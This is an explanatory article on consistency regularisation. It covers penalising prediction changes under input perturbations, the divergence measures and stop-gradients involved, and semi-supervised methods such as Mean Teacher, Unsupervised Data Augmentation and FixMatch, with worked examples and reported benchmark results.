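# Consistency regularisation: penalising prediction changes when the input is perturbed

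## What is consistency regularisation?

Consistency regularisation is a way of training machine-learning models to keep their predictions stable when the input changes in ways that should not matter. It adds a penalty for changes in the prediction to the training loss, the number that training minimises. Researchers developed the method mainly for image classifiers, where it became a common way to learn from unlabelled images, and later applied it to language models.

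A classifier might give a 95% probability to "dog" for a photograph of a dog, but only 60% after a tenth of the pixels are blanked out. The photograph still shows a dog, so the correct label hasn't changed. Consistency regularisation penalises this change in prediction during training. The training program runs the model on both versions of the photograph, measures the difference between the two predictions, and adjusts the model's parameters to reduce it.

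The change to the input is called a *perturbation*. Blanking pixels is an example of *masking*, which replaces part of an input with a blank, a random value or another token. Other perturbations include adding noise, cropping, paraphrasing and adding an irrelevant remark to a prompt. The added loss term is called the *consistency penalty*. The intuition behind consistency regularisation, given in *Realistic Evaluation of Deep Semi-Supervised Learning Algorithms* (2018), is that realistic perturbations of a data point should not change the model's output by much.

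### The objective

A classifier's prediction is a probability distribution over the possible answers, so its numbers sum to one. To keep the arithmetic short, suppose the only answers are "dog" and "not dog". The prediction is then (0.95, 0.05) for the clean photograph and (0.60, 0.40) for the blanked one.

Ordinary training compares the model's prediction with the correct label using a *task loss*, usually cross-entropy. For a single correct label, cross-entropy is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave that label. The task loss for the clean photograph is −ln 0.95 = 0.051.

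The consistency penalty compares two predictions with each other, so it needs a measure of distance between distributions. A common one is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For distributions P and Q over the possible answers c,

KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(c) · ln( P(c) / Q(c) ).

It is zero when P and Q are identical, and it is asymmetric, because P supplies the weights in the sum. The Jensen–Shannon divergence removes the asymmetry by measuring how far each distribution lies from their average, M = ½(P + Q):

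JS(P, Q) = ½ KL(P ‖ M) + ½ KL(Q ‖ M).

For the dog photograph the measures come out as follows.

| Measure | Value | Largest possible value |
|---|---|---|
| KL(clean ‖ blanked) | 0.333 | none |
| KL(blanked ‖ clean) | 0.556 | none |
| Jensen–Shannon divergence | 0.097 | ln 2 ≈ 0.693 |
| Sum of squared differences | 0.245 | 2 |

The blanked prediction gives "not dog" a probability of 40%, eight times the 5% in the clean prediction. The second figure is larger than the first because the reversed divergence weights this eightfold difference by 0.40 instead of 0.05.

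The full objective adds the penalty to the task loss:

total loss = task loss + λ · D(prediction on x, prediction on perturbed x).

Here D is the chosen distance and λ is the *weight*, which the developer sets. With λ = 1 and the first KL divergence, the loss on the dog photograph is 0.051 + 0.333 = 0.384, and the inconsistency accounts for 87% of it. With λ = 0.1, it accounts for about two fifths. *Sample Efficiency of Data Augmentation Consistency Regularization* (Yang, Dong and colleagues, 2022) sums the penalty over every training example and several perturbed copies of each. It also considers the limit in which λ grows without bound. The penalty then becomes a constraint, and training picks the model that fits the labels best among those that treat the clean and perturbed versions identically. This constraint is reasonable only if the perturbation never changes the right answer.

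The correct label appears in the task loss and nowhere in the penalty, which is why the method can also use unlabelled data.

### Four choices in every version

Anyone applying the method must choose what to perturb, what to compare, how to measure the distance, and which of the two predictions, if either, to hold fixed as the target.

Choosing a perturbation requires a judgement about which changes to the input preserve its label. A handwritten 6 rotated by ten degrees is still a 6, but rotated by 180 degrees it becomes a 9. Yang and colleagues formally require the label probabilities to be the same given the perturbed input as given the original. The loss function doesn't check this condition, so the developer assumes it holds when choosing the perturbation.

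Most versions compare the model's final outputs, but some compare its internal representations. *Squared ℓ2 Norm as Consistency Loss for Leveraging Augmented Data* (2020) cites earlier work that compared output probabilities, logits (the raw scores that a classifier converts into probabilities) and the internal representations of speech recognisers. Some perturbations should change the prediction. When a model labels every pixel of a street scene and the perturbation bends the picture, the correct labels bend too. *Revisiting Consistency for Semi-Supervised Semantic Segmentation* (2023) therefore applies the same bend to the prediction on the original picture before comparing it with the prediction on the bent one.

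No distance measure has proved best everywhere. Tarvainen and Valpola (2017), in *Mean teachers are better role models*, thought KL divergence was the more natural choice, but mean squared error worked better when they tested a range of measures between the two on photographs of house numbers. Cross-entropy between the two predictions is another option. If the clean prediction is a fixed target, cross-entropy and KL(clean ‖ perturbed) differ only by a constant, so they train the model identically.

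The choice of target matters because the model can reduce the penalty by changing either prediction. In the dog example, the penalty vanishes if the blanked prediction rises to 95%, but also if the clean prediction sinks to 60%. A *stop-gradient* treats one prediction as a constant, so the penalty adjusts the model only through the other. Applied to the clean prediction, it blocks the direct route to the second outcome. The model or copy that supplies the constant is the *teacher*, and the one that learns to match it is the *student*. They may share all their parameters. *Revisiting Consistency for Semi-Supervised Semantic Segmentation* argues for a clean teacher and a perturbed student, because strong perturbations make predictions less reliable and therefore worse as targets. In its experiments, this arrangement gave better results than training both sides and used about half the memory,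 though other methods do train both.

### Data augmentation and dropout

Data augmentation, an older and more widespread technique, also uses perturbed inputs, but it adds the blanked photograph to the training set with the label "dog" and trains on it like any other example. In the opening case, augmentation adds a loss of −ln 0.60 = 0.511, which measures how far the prediction is from the true label, whereas the consistency penalty adds 0.333, which measures how far it is from the model's prediction for the original photograph.

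Augmentation penalises a wrong prediction even when the model makes the same prediction on both versions of the photograph, whereas the consistency penalty does not. If the model gives the dog a 5% probability on both versions, the augmentation loss on the blanked copy is −ln 0.05 = 3.0 and the consistency penalty is zero. The consistency penalty measures only whether the predictions agree, so the task loss is still needed to train the model towards the right answer.

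Yang and colleagues compared augmentation with the consistency penalty on CIFAR-100, a collection of small pictures in a hundred classes. They used 10,000 labelled images, the same network and seven perturbed copies of each image. Augmentation reached 69.40% accuracy and the penalty, at the best weight they tried, reached 70.56%. With only one perturbed copy of each image, the penalty's advantage was larger, at 70.06% against 67.92%. But when they applied ten random transformations in a row to each image, augmentation did better, with 69.66% against 68.95%. They attribute this to distortion that sometimes changed what the picture showed, so that the penalty enforced agreement between predictions that should have differed. The gains are modest and depend on choosing perturbations that preserve what the picture shows.

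A related family of penalties perturbs the network instead of the input. Dropout, a standard training technique, switches off a random selection of a network's internal units at each step, so two runs on the same input give slightly different predictions. In *R-Drop*, Liang, Wu and colleagues (2021) run each example through the network twice with different units switched off and penalise the average of the two KL divergences between the predictions, with neither prediction held fixed. On eight translation tasks, this raised the average BLEU score, a measure of overlap with human translations, from 32.44 to 34.68. *Semi-Supervised and Unsupervised Deep Visual Learning* (2022), a survey, classes both input variation and model variation as consistency regularisation. However, agreement between two runs on an identical input is evidence that the network is stable, and does not directly show which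 parts of the input the prediction needs.

### Origins

The idea grew out of training with noise. By 1991 Sietsma and Dow had shown in experiments that random noise on the inputs could help a neural network generalise to new data. Bishop (1995), in *Training with Noise is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization*, explained why. For small noise and a squared-error loss, training on noisy inputs with their labels leads to the same solution as training on clean inputs with an extra penalty,

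η² · ½ Σ (∂y/∂x)²,

averaged over the data, where the sum runs over every pairing of an output y with an input x, and η² is the variance of the noise. The penalty is the squared sensitivity of the outputs to the inputs. A consistency penalty that uses squared differences and small noise approximates the same quantity, so in this limit augmentation and consistency regularisation nearly coincide. What remains different is the control: under augmentation the strength of the penalty depends on the size of the noise, while λ sets it separately.

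Simard, Victorri and colleagues had already used that separation in *Tangent Prop* in 1991. They wanted a character recogniser whose output would not change under small rotations or shifts. For each training image, they computed the direction in which its pixels move under a slight rotation and penalised any change in the output along that direction. They objected to training on distorted copies because the copies closely resemble the originals and so add little information for the extra computation they require. In a small test, fitting a curve with three flat stretches, performance became stable after 1,300 passes through the data with the penalty, compared with 8,000 with distorted copies.

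The modern form arrived with Bachman, Alsharif and Precup (2014), in *Learning with Pseudo-Ensembles*. A pseudo-ensemble is the set of "child" networks produced by randomly perturbing one "parent" network, and their penalty, which they could apply at every layer, makes the children behave alike. Input noise is the special case in which the perturbed layer is a first layer that merely copies the input. On handwritten digits, they computed the task loss from the unperturbed parent alone, so perturbation affected training only through the penalty, a KL divergence between clean and perturbed outputs. The error was 1.08%, against 1.05% for ordinary dropout, so the penalty alone reproduced nearly all of dropout's benefit.

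Two 2016 papers extended the idea in different directions. Sajjadi, Javanmardi and Tasdizen (2016), in *Regularization With Stochastic Transformations and Perturbations for Deep Semi-Supervised Learning*, passed each image through the network four or five times, with random transformations and dropout, and summed the squared differences between every pair of predictions. They stressed that this needs no labels. Because the penalty alone permits useless solutions, in which the predictions agree but none is sensible, they added a second term that pushes each prediction towards exactly one class. Zheng, Song and colleagues (2016), in *Improving the Robustness of Deep Neural Networks via Stability Training*, aimed to keep outputs stable when images are compressed, rescaled or cropped. Laermann, Samek and Strodthoff (2019), in *Achieving Generalizable Robustness of Deep Neural Networks by Stability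 Training*, compared that method with augmentation on the large ImageNet collection. They found that it matched or beat augmentation for specific transformations and protected against a broader range of distortions absent from training.

### Stable features, spurious features and the hope

*Invariance* means that an output stays the same when the input changes in a particular way. For example, a classifier may be invariant to cropping but not to changes in lighting.

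Much of the interest in consistency training comes from the further claim that invariance makes a model rely on the right features. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019) give the standard example in *Invariant Risk Minimization*. Most training photographs of cows show green pasture, and most photographs of camels show desert. A classifier can do well on such data by labelling green landscapes "cow" and beige ones "camel", but it will then fail on a cow on a beach. The animal's shape is a *stable feature*, because its relation to the right answer holds across the settings where the model will be used. The background is a *spurious feature*, which predicts the answer in the training data but not reliably elsewhere. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025) defines the distinction using probabilities. Given the label, the stable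 part of the input has the same distribution in training and in testing, and the spurious part does not. By this definition, whether a feature is spurious depends on where the model is used, so green is a good sign of a cow if the model will only be used on photographs of cows in pastures.

The problem occurs in real systems. Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018), in *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, showed that a commercial image-recognition system labelled a cow correctly in a pasture but missed one on a beach. They then trained a classifier on pictures from automatic wildlife cameras. Its error was 19.06% at the camera sites it had trained on and 41.04% at new sites in the same region. Backgrounds explain only part of such gaps, since the error still rose from 8.14% to 19.56% when the researchers cropped the pictures to the animals. CLIP, a family of models that match pictures with text, shows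 a similar pattern. *SwordBench* (2026) describes a test set on which CLIP's accuracy drops significantly for animals in unusual surroundings, such as polar bears on grass. According to *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025), however, the drop persists after the background is removed. *Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) warns that models that answer questions about images may take the same shortcuts, even where the object itself is absent.

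The hope is that consistency training will make a model rely on stable features. The reasoning is that if a prediction stays the same when the input is perturbed, it must depend on what the perturbation left unchanged. With the right perturbations, an image classifier would then have to rely on the animal in the picture.

This hope needs testing, because the inference behind it can fail in three ways. Blanking a random tenth of the pixels leaves most of both the cow and the grass in place, so a classifier that relies on the colour green incurs no penalty. A prediction can also stay the same when a feature the model normally uses is removed, if a second feature is enough to support it. Finally, a model that gives every picture the same answer is invariant to every perturbation. Arjovsky and colleagues similarly point out that a predictor that uses no features is invariant but has little predictive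 power.

Training against perturbations can also backfire, according to experiments by Moayeri and colleagues cited in *Corner Cases* (2025). The experiments used adversarial training, which exposes a model to small perturbations designed to mislead it. This training increased the models' reliance on spurious features when the perturbations were too small to break the link between those features and the label.

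## How does the penalty change what a model learns?

A consistency penalty makes a model's predictions less sensitive to the perturbations used in training. For small perturbations, a short derivation shows which sensitivities the penalty reduces. Masking changes the input much more, and the penalty's effect then depends on which features remain and which of the two predictions training adjusts.

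### Small perturbations

Suppose the perturbation adds a small vector δ to the input x, and let p_c(x) be the probability that the model gives to answer c. The KL divergence between the clean and perturbed predictions is

KL(p(x) ‖ p(x+δ)) = −Σ p_c(x) · [ln p_c(x+δ) − ln p_c(x)].

A Taylor expansion approximates the bracket with a slope term and a curvature term:

ln p_c(x+δ) − ln p_c(x) ≈ g_cᵀδ + ½ δᵀH_cδ.

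Here g_c is the gradient of ln p_c, which lists its slope with respect to each number in the input, and H_c is the matrix of second derivatives of ln p_c.

The slope term drops out of the sum. Each p_c·g_c equals the gradient of p_c, so Σ p_c·g_c is the gradient of Σ p_c, which is always one and therefore has no slope. The curvature matrix is H_c = (∇²p_c)/p_c − g_c g_cᵀ, and the part containing ∇²p_c cancels for the same reason. This leaves

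KL(p(x) ‖ p(x+δ)) ≈ ½ δᵀFδ, where F = Σ p_c · g_c g_cᵀ.

The matrix F is the *Fisher information* of the output with respect to the input. The product δᵀFδ averages (g_cᵀδ)² over the answers, so it measures how fast the log-probabilities change as the input moves along δ. Doubling the perturbation quadruples the penalty. Bishop's penalty for squared error also sums squared slopes, but F divides the squared slope of each p_c by p_c, which gives more weight to changes in unlikely answers.

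The choice of divergence hardly matters at this scale. *Posterior Differential Regularization with f-divergence for Improving Model Robustness* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2020) shows that the same matrix appears for a family of divergences, including both directions of KL and the Jensen–Shannon divergence. Only the constant in front differs. It is ⅛ for Jensen–Shannon instead of ½, and a larger λ can make up the difference.

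The choice of δ matters much more. If δ is random noise with variance σ² in each input number, the average penalty is ½σ² times the trace of F. The trace is the sum of F's eigenvalues, each of which gives the model's squared sensitivity along one of a set of perpendicular directions, so random noise penalises sensitivity summed over all directions. The worst perturbation of length ε points along the most sensitive direction and gives a penalty of ½ε² times the largest eigenvalue, as Abbas, Kivinen and Raiko (2016) derive in *Understanding Regularization by Virtual Adversarial Training, Ladder Networks and Others*.

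These penalties can differ greatly. A colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels contains 3,072 numbers, but with ten classes F has at most nine non-zero eigenvalues, because the ten probabilities must sum to one. Most of a random step therefore goes in directions that barely affect the output. The penalty for the worst step is at least 3,072 / 9, or about 341, times the average penalty for a random step of the same length.

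### Virtual adversarial training

For each input, the method in *Virtual Adversarial Training* (Miyato, Maeda and colleagues, 2017) searches for the worst-case perturbation, which is the step of length ε that changes the prediction most. It then penalises the KL divergence between the clean prediction, held fixed as the target, and the prediction after that step. Ordinary adversarial training requires a label because it looks for the step that most damages the correct answer. Virtual adversarial training uses the model's current prediction in place of the label, hence "virtual", so it also works on unlabelled data.

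Finding the step takes some care, because the divergence has zero slope at δ = 0 and its gradient there gives no direction. Computing F and its eigenvectors directly would be too slow for a large input. Miyato and colleagues instead use power iteration:

1. Draw a random direction d of length one.
2. Move the input a tiny distance ξ along d (they used one millionth) and compute the gradient of the divergence with respect to the perturbation. By the formula above, this is approximately ξFd.
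3. Rescale the result to length one and use it as the new d.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 as often as desired, then scale d to length ε.

Each multiplication by F scales the part of d along each eigenvector by the corresponding eigenvalue, so the part with the largest eigenvalue soon dominates. One repetition was enough in practice. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes, the error with 4,000 labels was 14.18% with one repetition, 14.19% with two and 14.25% with four. With one repetition, training takes at most three times as much computation as it does without the penalty.

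Worst-case steps also gave better results than random steps. On handwritten digits with every label available, the error was 1.11% without a penalty, 0.84% with random steps and 0.64% with worst-case steps. On CIFAR-10 with 4,000 labels and a smaller network, the error was 18.56% with random steps and 14.87% with worst-case steps. Random steps vary more from one update to the next, and this noise might explain part of the gap. Miyato and colleagues tested this on the digits by averaging nine random perturbations per update and tuning the penalty's weight. This brought the noise at the start of training down to the level of the worst-case method, but random steps still did worse.

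Worst-case noise improves accuracy more than random noise on some tests but lowers it on others. Cheng and colleagues added small noise to the word vectors of BERT, a language model, while training it to judge whether one sentence implies another. They tested it on HANS, a test set on which models do badly if they rely on the words the two sentences share. Random noise raised accuracy from 58.4% to 59.9%, and worst-case noise raised it to 67.7%. They also trained BERT to classify film reviews as positive or negative and tested it on reviews in a different style. Random noise raised accuracy from 87.7% to 88.7%, while worst-case noise lowered it to 86.7%.

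The most useful perturbations can be large. On CIFAR-10, the step length that worked best produced pictures that Miyato and colleagues describe as "on the verge of total corruption". At that length, the formula still gives a useful direction, but it no longer gives an accurate value for the penalty.

### Masking as a large step

Masking goes further still, because it removes a feature entirely. A model with two input features shows the effect. Suppose the probability of "dog" is

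p = 1 / (1 + e^−(2x₁ + x₂)),

so that the features have weights 2 and 1. At the input (1, 1) the weighted sum is 3 and p = 0.953. For this model F is p(1 − p) times the matrix of products of the weights, which makes it easy to compare the approximation with the exact divergence. The divergences are in nats, the unit that comes from using natural logarithms.

| Change to the input | New prediction | Exact KL(clean ‖ perturbed) | Approximation ½ δᵀFδ |
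|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ falls from 1 to 0.9 | 0.943 | 0.00096 | 0.00090 |
| x₂ falls from 1 to 0 | 0.881 | 0.031 | 0.023 |
| x₁ falls from 1 to 0 | 0.731 | 0.170 | 0.090 |

The approximation is close for the small step but underestimates the divergence by almost half when x₁ is removed. Under masking, the penalty measures how much the prediction depends on having the feature at all, rather than the local slope. The penalty for removing x₁ is more than five times the penalty for removing x₂ because the model relies more on x₁.

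Training can reduce the divergence caused by removing x₁ in two ways. It can lower the weight on x₁ from 2 to 1, which cuts the divergence from 0.170 to 0.067 and also lowers the clean prediction to 0.881. Or it can raise the weight on x₂ from 1 to 2, which cuts the divergence to 0.073 and raises the clean prediction to 0.982. With the second change, the model still uses x₁ but depends on it less.

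Either way, the prediction depends less on whatever the developer masks. If x₁ is the animal's shape and x₂ is the grass behind it, masking x₁ trains the model to rely less on the shape. If x₁ were the grass and x₂ the shape, every number in the table would be the same. The penalty does not depend on whether a feature is stable or spurious, so the developer has to make that distinction when choosing what to mask. Masking both features equally often does not solve the problem, because the penalty is then larger for the feature the model uses more, stable or not. Saliency guided training masks the features with the smallest gradients, here x₂, so it mostly reduces reliance on what the model already uses least.

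### Collapse to a constant prediction

A constant prediction satisfies the penalty however large the perturbation. In the two-feature model, setting both weights to zero produces one.

The task loss normally prevents the model from collapsing to a constant prediction. If dogs make up half of the labelled examples, the best constant prediction is 50%, which gives a task loss of ln 2 ≈ 0.693 per example. The original weights have a task loss of 0.049 at the input (1, 1), and adding the full penalty for masking x₁ with λ = 1 raises the total to 0.218. Collapsing would therefore increase the loss, although a large enough λ would reverse the comparison. *Revisiting Consistency for Semi-Supervised Semantic Segmentation* also says that labelled examples keep trivial solutions from being much of a problem. Without labels, requiring confident predictions would not prevent collapse, because a model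 that predicts "dog" with certainty for every photograph also satisfies the extra term of Sajjadi and colleagues, which pushes each prediction towards a single class.

Labels that apply only to clean inputs are less effective at stopping a network from satisfying the penalty by giving similar predictions for all perturbed inputs. This sometimes happened in *Revisiting Consistency for Semi-Supervised Semantic Segmentation* when both the teacher and the student received perturbed pictures, and the networks then learned nothing useful about the pictures' contents from the penalty.

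Collapse can also be partial. In *Rethinking Invariance Regularization in Adversarial Training to Improve Robustness-Accuracy Trade-off*, Waseda, Chang and Echizen (2024) penalised differences between a network's internal representations of clean and adversarial images. When they trained both sides without further safeguards, the average cosine similarity between the representations reached 0.9985, where 1 means that they point in the same direction. This was the highest of any method they compared, but the representations separated the classes relatively poorly. High consistency is therefore weak evidence of a good model unless the model is also accurate.

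Researchers often use a stop-gradient as a further safeguard, but its role in preventing collapse is less clear. *Revisiting Consistency for Semi-Supervised Semantic Segmentation* cites work in which networks trained without labels avoided collapse with a simple fixed-target penalty. *AC-JEPA* (2026), which trains a model to translate images into symbolic notation, uses the stop-gradient only to steady the clean target and adds a separate loss term to control collapse. *PRISM* (2026), a method for removing reflections from photographs, tested the effect of removing the stop-gradient. Its penalty compares two passes of the same model, and the stop-gradient was meant to keep the first-pass predictions from shrinking to a constant. Removing it lowered average image quality from 27.90 to 27.78 decibels. This suggests that the stop-gradient helps slightly, but the model evidently did not collapse,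 since constant images would have scored far lower.

### The direction of KL and the stop-gradient

For large steps the two directions of KL are no longer interchangeable. Removing x₁ from the two-feature model gives KL(clean ‖ masked) = 0.170 but KL(masked ‖ clean) = 0.273. The directions also train the student differently. *STEPS* (2026), which applies the two divergences to language models, derives the gradients for a fixed teacher. Let q_v be the teacher's probability for answer v, p_v the student's, and ℓ_v the student's logit, the raw score behind p_v. Then

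- for KL(teacher ‖ student), the gradient with respect to ℓ_v is p_v − q_v;
- for KL(student ‖ teacher), it is p_v · (r_v − r̄), where r_v = ln(p_v / q_v) and r̄ is the average of r_v under the student's probabilities.

The two directions of KL differ most when the student gives almost no probability to an answer that is plausible under the teacher. In an example from *STEPS*, the teacher's probabilities for three answers are 0.200, 0.020 and 0.780, and the student's are 0.001, 0.699 and 0.300. For the first answer, KL(teacher ‖ student) pushes the student's logit up with a gradient of size 0.199. With KL(student ‖ teacher), the size is only 0.0075, because the gradient is multiplied by the student's probability of 0.001. Developers therefore have reason to put the clean teacher first if they want perturbed predictions to recover answers that the perturbation has nearly eliminated.

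Experiments with small noise don't show that either KL or Jensen–Shannon is clearly better. Cheng and colleagues compared the two by adding random noise of length 0.001 to each word vector. Jensen–Shannon gave the larger average gain on data like the training set (1.1 points against 0.7) and on adversarial test sets (2.5 against 1.4), while KL gave the larger gain when the subject or style changed (1.6 against 0.9). Under the second-order formula, divergences should differ only by a constant factor for steps this small, so tuning and chance may explain these gaps as much as the choice of divergence does.

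The stop-gradient changes only the direction of the update, not the size of the penalty, as *Improving Generalization Robustness of Multimodal RLVR* (2026) notes of its own penalty on perturbed prompts. In the two-feature model, it determines how training compensates for losing x₁. The gradients of KL(clean ‖ masked) with x₁ masked are given below, and training moves each weight against its gradient.

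| | Gradient on the weight of x₁ | Gradient on the weight of x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Training both sides | 0.090 | −0.131 |
| Clean prediction fixed | 0 | −0.222 |

When both predictions are trained, the penalty lowers the weight on x₁ and raises the weight on x₂. When the clean prediction is held fixed, the penalty acts only through the masked input, where x₁ is zero, so it does not change the weight on x₁ and raises the weight on x₂ faster. These effects are harder to separate in a deep network, because its parts share parameters, but a fixed clean target still trains the features that remain after masking to reproduce the clean prediction.

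The quality of the clean prediction is therefore crucial, because the stop-gradient keeps the penalty from pulling that prediction toward the perturbed one, whether it is good or bad. If the model calls a photograph "cow" because of the grass, training against this fixed target teaches it to give the same answer when part of the photograph is missing.

### Fixed clean targets compared with training both sides

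*Revisiting Consistency for Semi-Supervised Semantic Segmentation* provides the most direct comparison. It reports results for one type of network trained on CIFAR-10 with different numbers of labels, using strong perturbations that altered the colours and warped the shapes. The table gives test accuracy in per cent.

| Training method | 250 labels | 1,000 labels | 4,000 labels | 50,000 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
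| Labels only | 31.8 | 59.3 | 81.0 | 94.7 |
| Labels only, half of each batch perturbed | 48.7 | 67.2 | 81.7 | 95.0 |
| Perturbed teacher, clean student | 27.7 | 51.7 | 69.3 | 91.6 |
| Both sides trained, one clean | 30.3 | 54.8 | 72.9 | 95.9 |
| Clean teacher, perturbed student | 68.8 | 84.2 | 90.6 | 96.2 |

With 4,000 labels, the clean teacher raised accuracy by almost ten points over training on the labels alone, while training both sides lowered it by eight. When all 50,000 pictures had labels, the gap between the two methods shrank to 0.3 points, probably because the labels then kept every clean prediction close to the right answer.

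An example with two crescent-shaped clusters of points shows why a perturbed prediction is a poor target. A perturbation can push a point from one crescent towards labelled points in the other, where the model gives it the wrong class. If the perturbed prediction is the target, the model learns that wrong class for the original point too. Training both predictions to match each other combines this harmful effect with the useful one of correcting the perturbed prediction, and its results fall between those of the two one-way methods.

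An earlier study by the same group, *A baseline for semi-supervised learning of efficient semantic segmentation models*, found a larger failure. Grubišić, Oršić and Šegvić trained networks to label every pixel of a street scene, using labels for a quarter of the pictures. They scored the overlap between predicted and true regions, where 100% is perfect. Labels alone gave 61.5% and a clean teacher 65.3%, but training both sides gave 16.7% and a perturbed teacher 1.6%. The networks trained with a perturbed teacher had overfitted severely and had also learned to satisfy the penalty by making similar predictions for different pictures. The ranking was similar on a second street-scene dataset, although the penalty had to be weaker there to beat training on labels alone.

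Evidence from adversarial training is more mixed. Waseda and colleagues divide the two-sided penalty into "purification", which pulls the adversarial representation towards the clean one, and "corruption", which pulls the clean representation towards the adversarial one. With both parts, the penalty and the classification loss pushed more than 40% of the network's parameters in opposite directions. Keeping only the corruption part of the penalty made this conflict severe, while removing that part with a stop-gradient eased it.

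Reducing the conflict did not reliably improve results. Adding the stop-gradient alone improved accuracy on both clean and adversarial pictures in two of four combinations of network and dataset. In another, accuracy under attack fell from 46.50% to 45.21%. The researchers traced this to batch normalisation, a component that rescales a network's internal values using averages over each batch. It works badly when clean and adversarial pictures share averages. With separate averages for the two kinds of picture, adding the stop-gradient raised clean accuracy in all four combinations, by between 1.1 and 5.2 points, and accuracy under attack in three.

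The case for a fixed clean target is therefore strongest when perturbations are severe and labels are scarce. It is weaker when neither of the two predictions is more reliable, as in R-Drop, where training through both improved translation.

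## Why does it help when most data have no labels?

Photographs are easy to collect, but people have to label them, and labelling medical scans takes an expert. *Semi-supervised learning* reduces this work by training a model on a few labelled examples and many unlabelled ones. Consistency regularisation suits it because the penalty can be computed without labels. The model learns which class is which from the task loss on the labelled examples, and the penalty extends those classes to the unlabelled examples.

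### The low-density assumption

Consistency regularisation only works if inputs linked by perturbations share a class. The penalty is large when a boundary between two classes runs through a region where the data are dense, because the boundary then separates many inputs from their own perturbed versions. A boundary through a sparse region separates few of them. The penalty therefore pushes boundaries towards sparse regions, which helps if the true classes have gaps between them. The assumption that they do, called the *low-density assumption*, is less plausible for classes that shade into one another, such as the grades of a disease.

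*Realistic Evaluation of Deep Semi-Supervised Learning Algorithms* illustrates the idea with two crescents of points, only a few of which are labelled. A network trained only on the labelled points draws a boundary that ignores the shape of the crescents. The unlabelled points show where the gap between the crescents is.

Xie, Dai and colleagues (2019), in *Unsupervised Data Augmentation for Consistency Training*, use a graph to work out how many labels are needed. Each possible input is a point in the graph, and a line joins two inputs if a perturbation can turn one into the other. They assume that perturbations never change the class, can be reversed, and produce only inputs that could occur in the unlabelled data. Every connected group then contains a single class, so one labelled example is enough to label the whole group. Ordinary augmentation of the labelled examples reaches only their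 direct neighbours. With m randomly chosen labelled examples, the probability that a new input falls in a group without a label is

Σ P_i · (1 − P_i)^m,

where P_i is the share of the data in group i. With ten equally large groups and 20 labels, this probability is 12%. If the perturbations are too weak to connect each class, so that the data split into 100 equal groups, it rises to 82%. Stronger perturbations therefore reduce the number of labels needed, provided that they preserve the class. A perturbation that turned a 6 into a 9 would merge two classes into one group. The argument also assumes that the label spreads perfectly through each group, which training a real network does not guarantee.

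### Averaging the targets

Laine and Aila (2016), in *Temporal Ensembling for Semi-Supervised Learning*, introduced two methods. The simpler one, the *Π-model*, passes each image through the network twice, with different random shifts, flips, noise and dropout. Its loss is

cross-entropy on the labelled images + w(t) · mean squared difference between the two predictions,

where the weight w(t) starts at zero and grows during training. On CIFAR-10 with 4,000 labels, the error fell from 34.85% with labels alone to 12.36%.

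A target that comes from a single pass is noisy, because it depends on which units dropout switched off and how the image was shifted. *Temporal ensembling*, the second method, replaces it with a running average of the network's past predictions for the same image. After each pass through the training data, the average Z is updated with the latest prediction z:

Z ← αZ + (1 − α)z.

Dividing Z by 1 − αᵗ after t passes corrects for its starting value of zero. This gives a fixed target, so each image goes through the network only once per pass and training is about twice as fast. The error on CIFAR-10 barely changed, at 12.16%. On photographs of house numbers with 500 labels, the error fell from 6.65% to 5.12%.

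Temporal ensembling updates each target only once per pass through the data, which is slow for a large dataset. Tarvainen and Valpola solved this with *Mean Teacher*, which averages the network's parameters instead of its predictions. After every training step, the teacher's parameters θ′ move slightly towards the student's parameters θ:

θ′ ← αθ′ + (1 − α)θ.

With α = 0.999, the setting used for most of training, the average covers roughly the last thousand steps. The student learns from the teacher's predictions, and its improvements soon reach the teacher. On the house numbers with 250 labels, the error was 27.77% with labels alone, 9.69% with the Π-model and 4.35% with Mean Teacher. Mean Teacher's advantage over the Π-model disappeared when all 73,257 labels were used, with both at 2.50%.

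### Stronger perturbations

These methods used mild image perturbations, such as small shifts and flips. Virtual adversarial training had already replaced random noise with worst-case noise, but Xie and colleagues point out that this often adds artefacts not found in real images. Their method, *Unsupervised Data Augmentation*, uses large but realistic changes. For images, it applies randomly chosen operations from a standard image-processing library. For text, it translates a sentence from English into French and back, which usually produces a paraphrase. The penalty is the cross-entropy between a fixed prediction on the original and the prediction on the perturbed version.

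On CIFAR-10 with 4,000 labels, the error was 10.94% with cropping and flipping, 5.43% with a blanked-out square and 4.32% with the random operations. Changing the perturbation more than halved the error, a much larger gain than temporal ensembling achieved on this dataset by averaging the targets.

The best-known result is on film reviews, where the method reached an error of 4.20% with 20 labelled examples, compared with 4.51% for BERT trained on 25,000. But the 20-label model started from a copy of BERT that had been trained further on unlabelled reviews, and its error without the penalty was 6.50%. A network that started from random parameters had an error of 43.27% without the penalty and 25.23% with it. Pretraining therefore contributed more to the final result than the penalty did.

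### FixMatch

Unsupervised Data Augmentation also skips examples on which the model is unsure and adjusts the remaining targets to make them more confident. Sohn, Berthelot and colleagues (2020), in *FixMatch*, reduced this to a simpler procedure for each unlabelled image:

1. Flip or shift the image slightly and compute the model's prediction.
2. If no class has a probability of at least 0.95, skip the image.
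3. Otherwise, treat the most probable class as the correct label. This is a *pseudo-label*.
4. Distort the image strongly and train the model to predict the pseudo-label.

The last step uses the ordinary cross-entropy loss. Suppose the model gives "dog" 95% on the slightly changed photograph and 60% on the distorted one. The pseudo-label is "dog" and the loss is −ln 0.60 = 0.511, the same as in ordinary augmentation if a person had labelled the photograph "dog". If the first prediction had been 90%, the loss would have been zero.

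Sohn and colleagues reran the earlier methods with the same network and training code. The table gives the error on CIFAR-10 in per cent.

| Method | 250 labels | 4,000 labels |
|---|---|---|
| Π-model | 54.26 | 14.01 |
| Mean Teacher | 32.32 | 9.19 |
| Unsupervised Data Augmentation | 8.82 | 4.88 |
| FixMatch | 5.07 | 4.26 |

With 40 labels, four per class, FixMatch reached 88.61% accuracy using its better set of distortions. The large drop in error in the table comes between Mean Teacher and Unsupervised Data Augmentation, which adds strong perturbations. The drop from Unsupervised Data Augmentation to FixMatch is smaller and less certain, since Xie and colleagues had reported an error of 5.43% for Unsupervised Data Augmentation with 250 labels.

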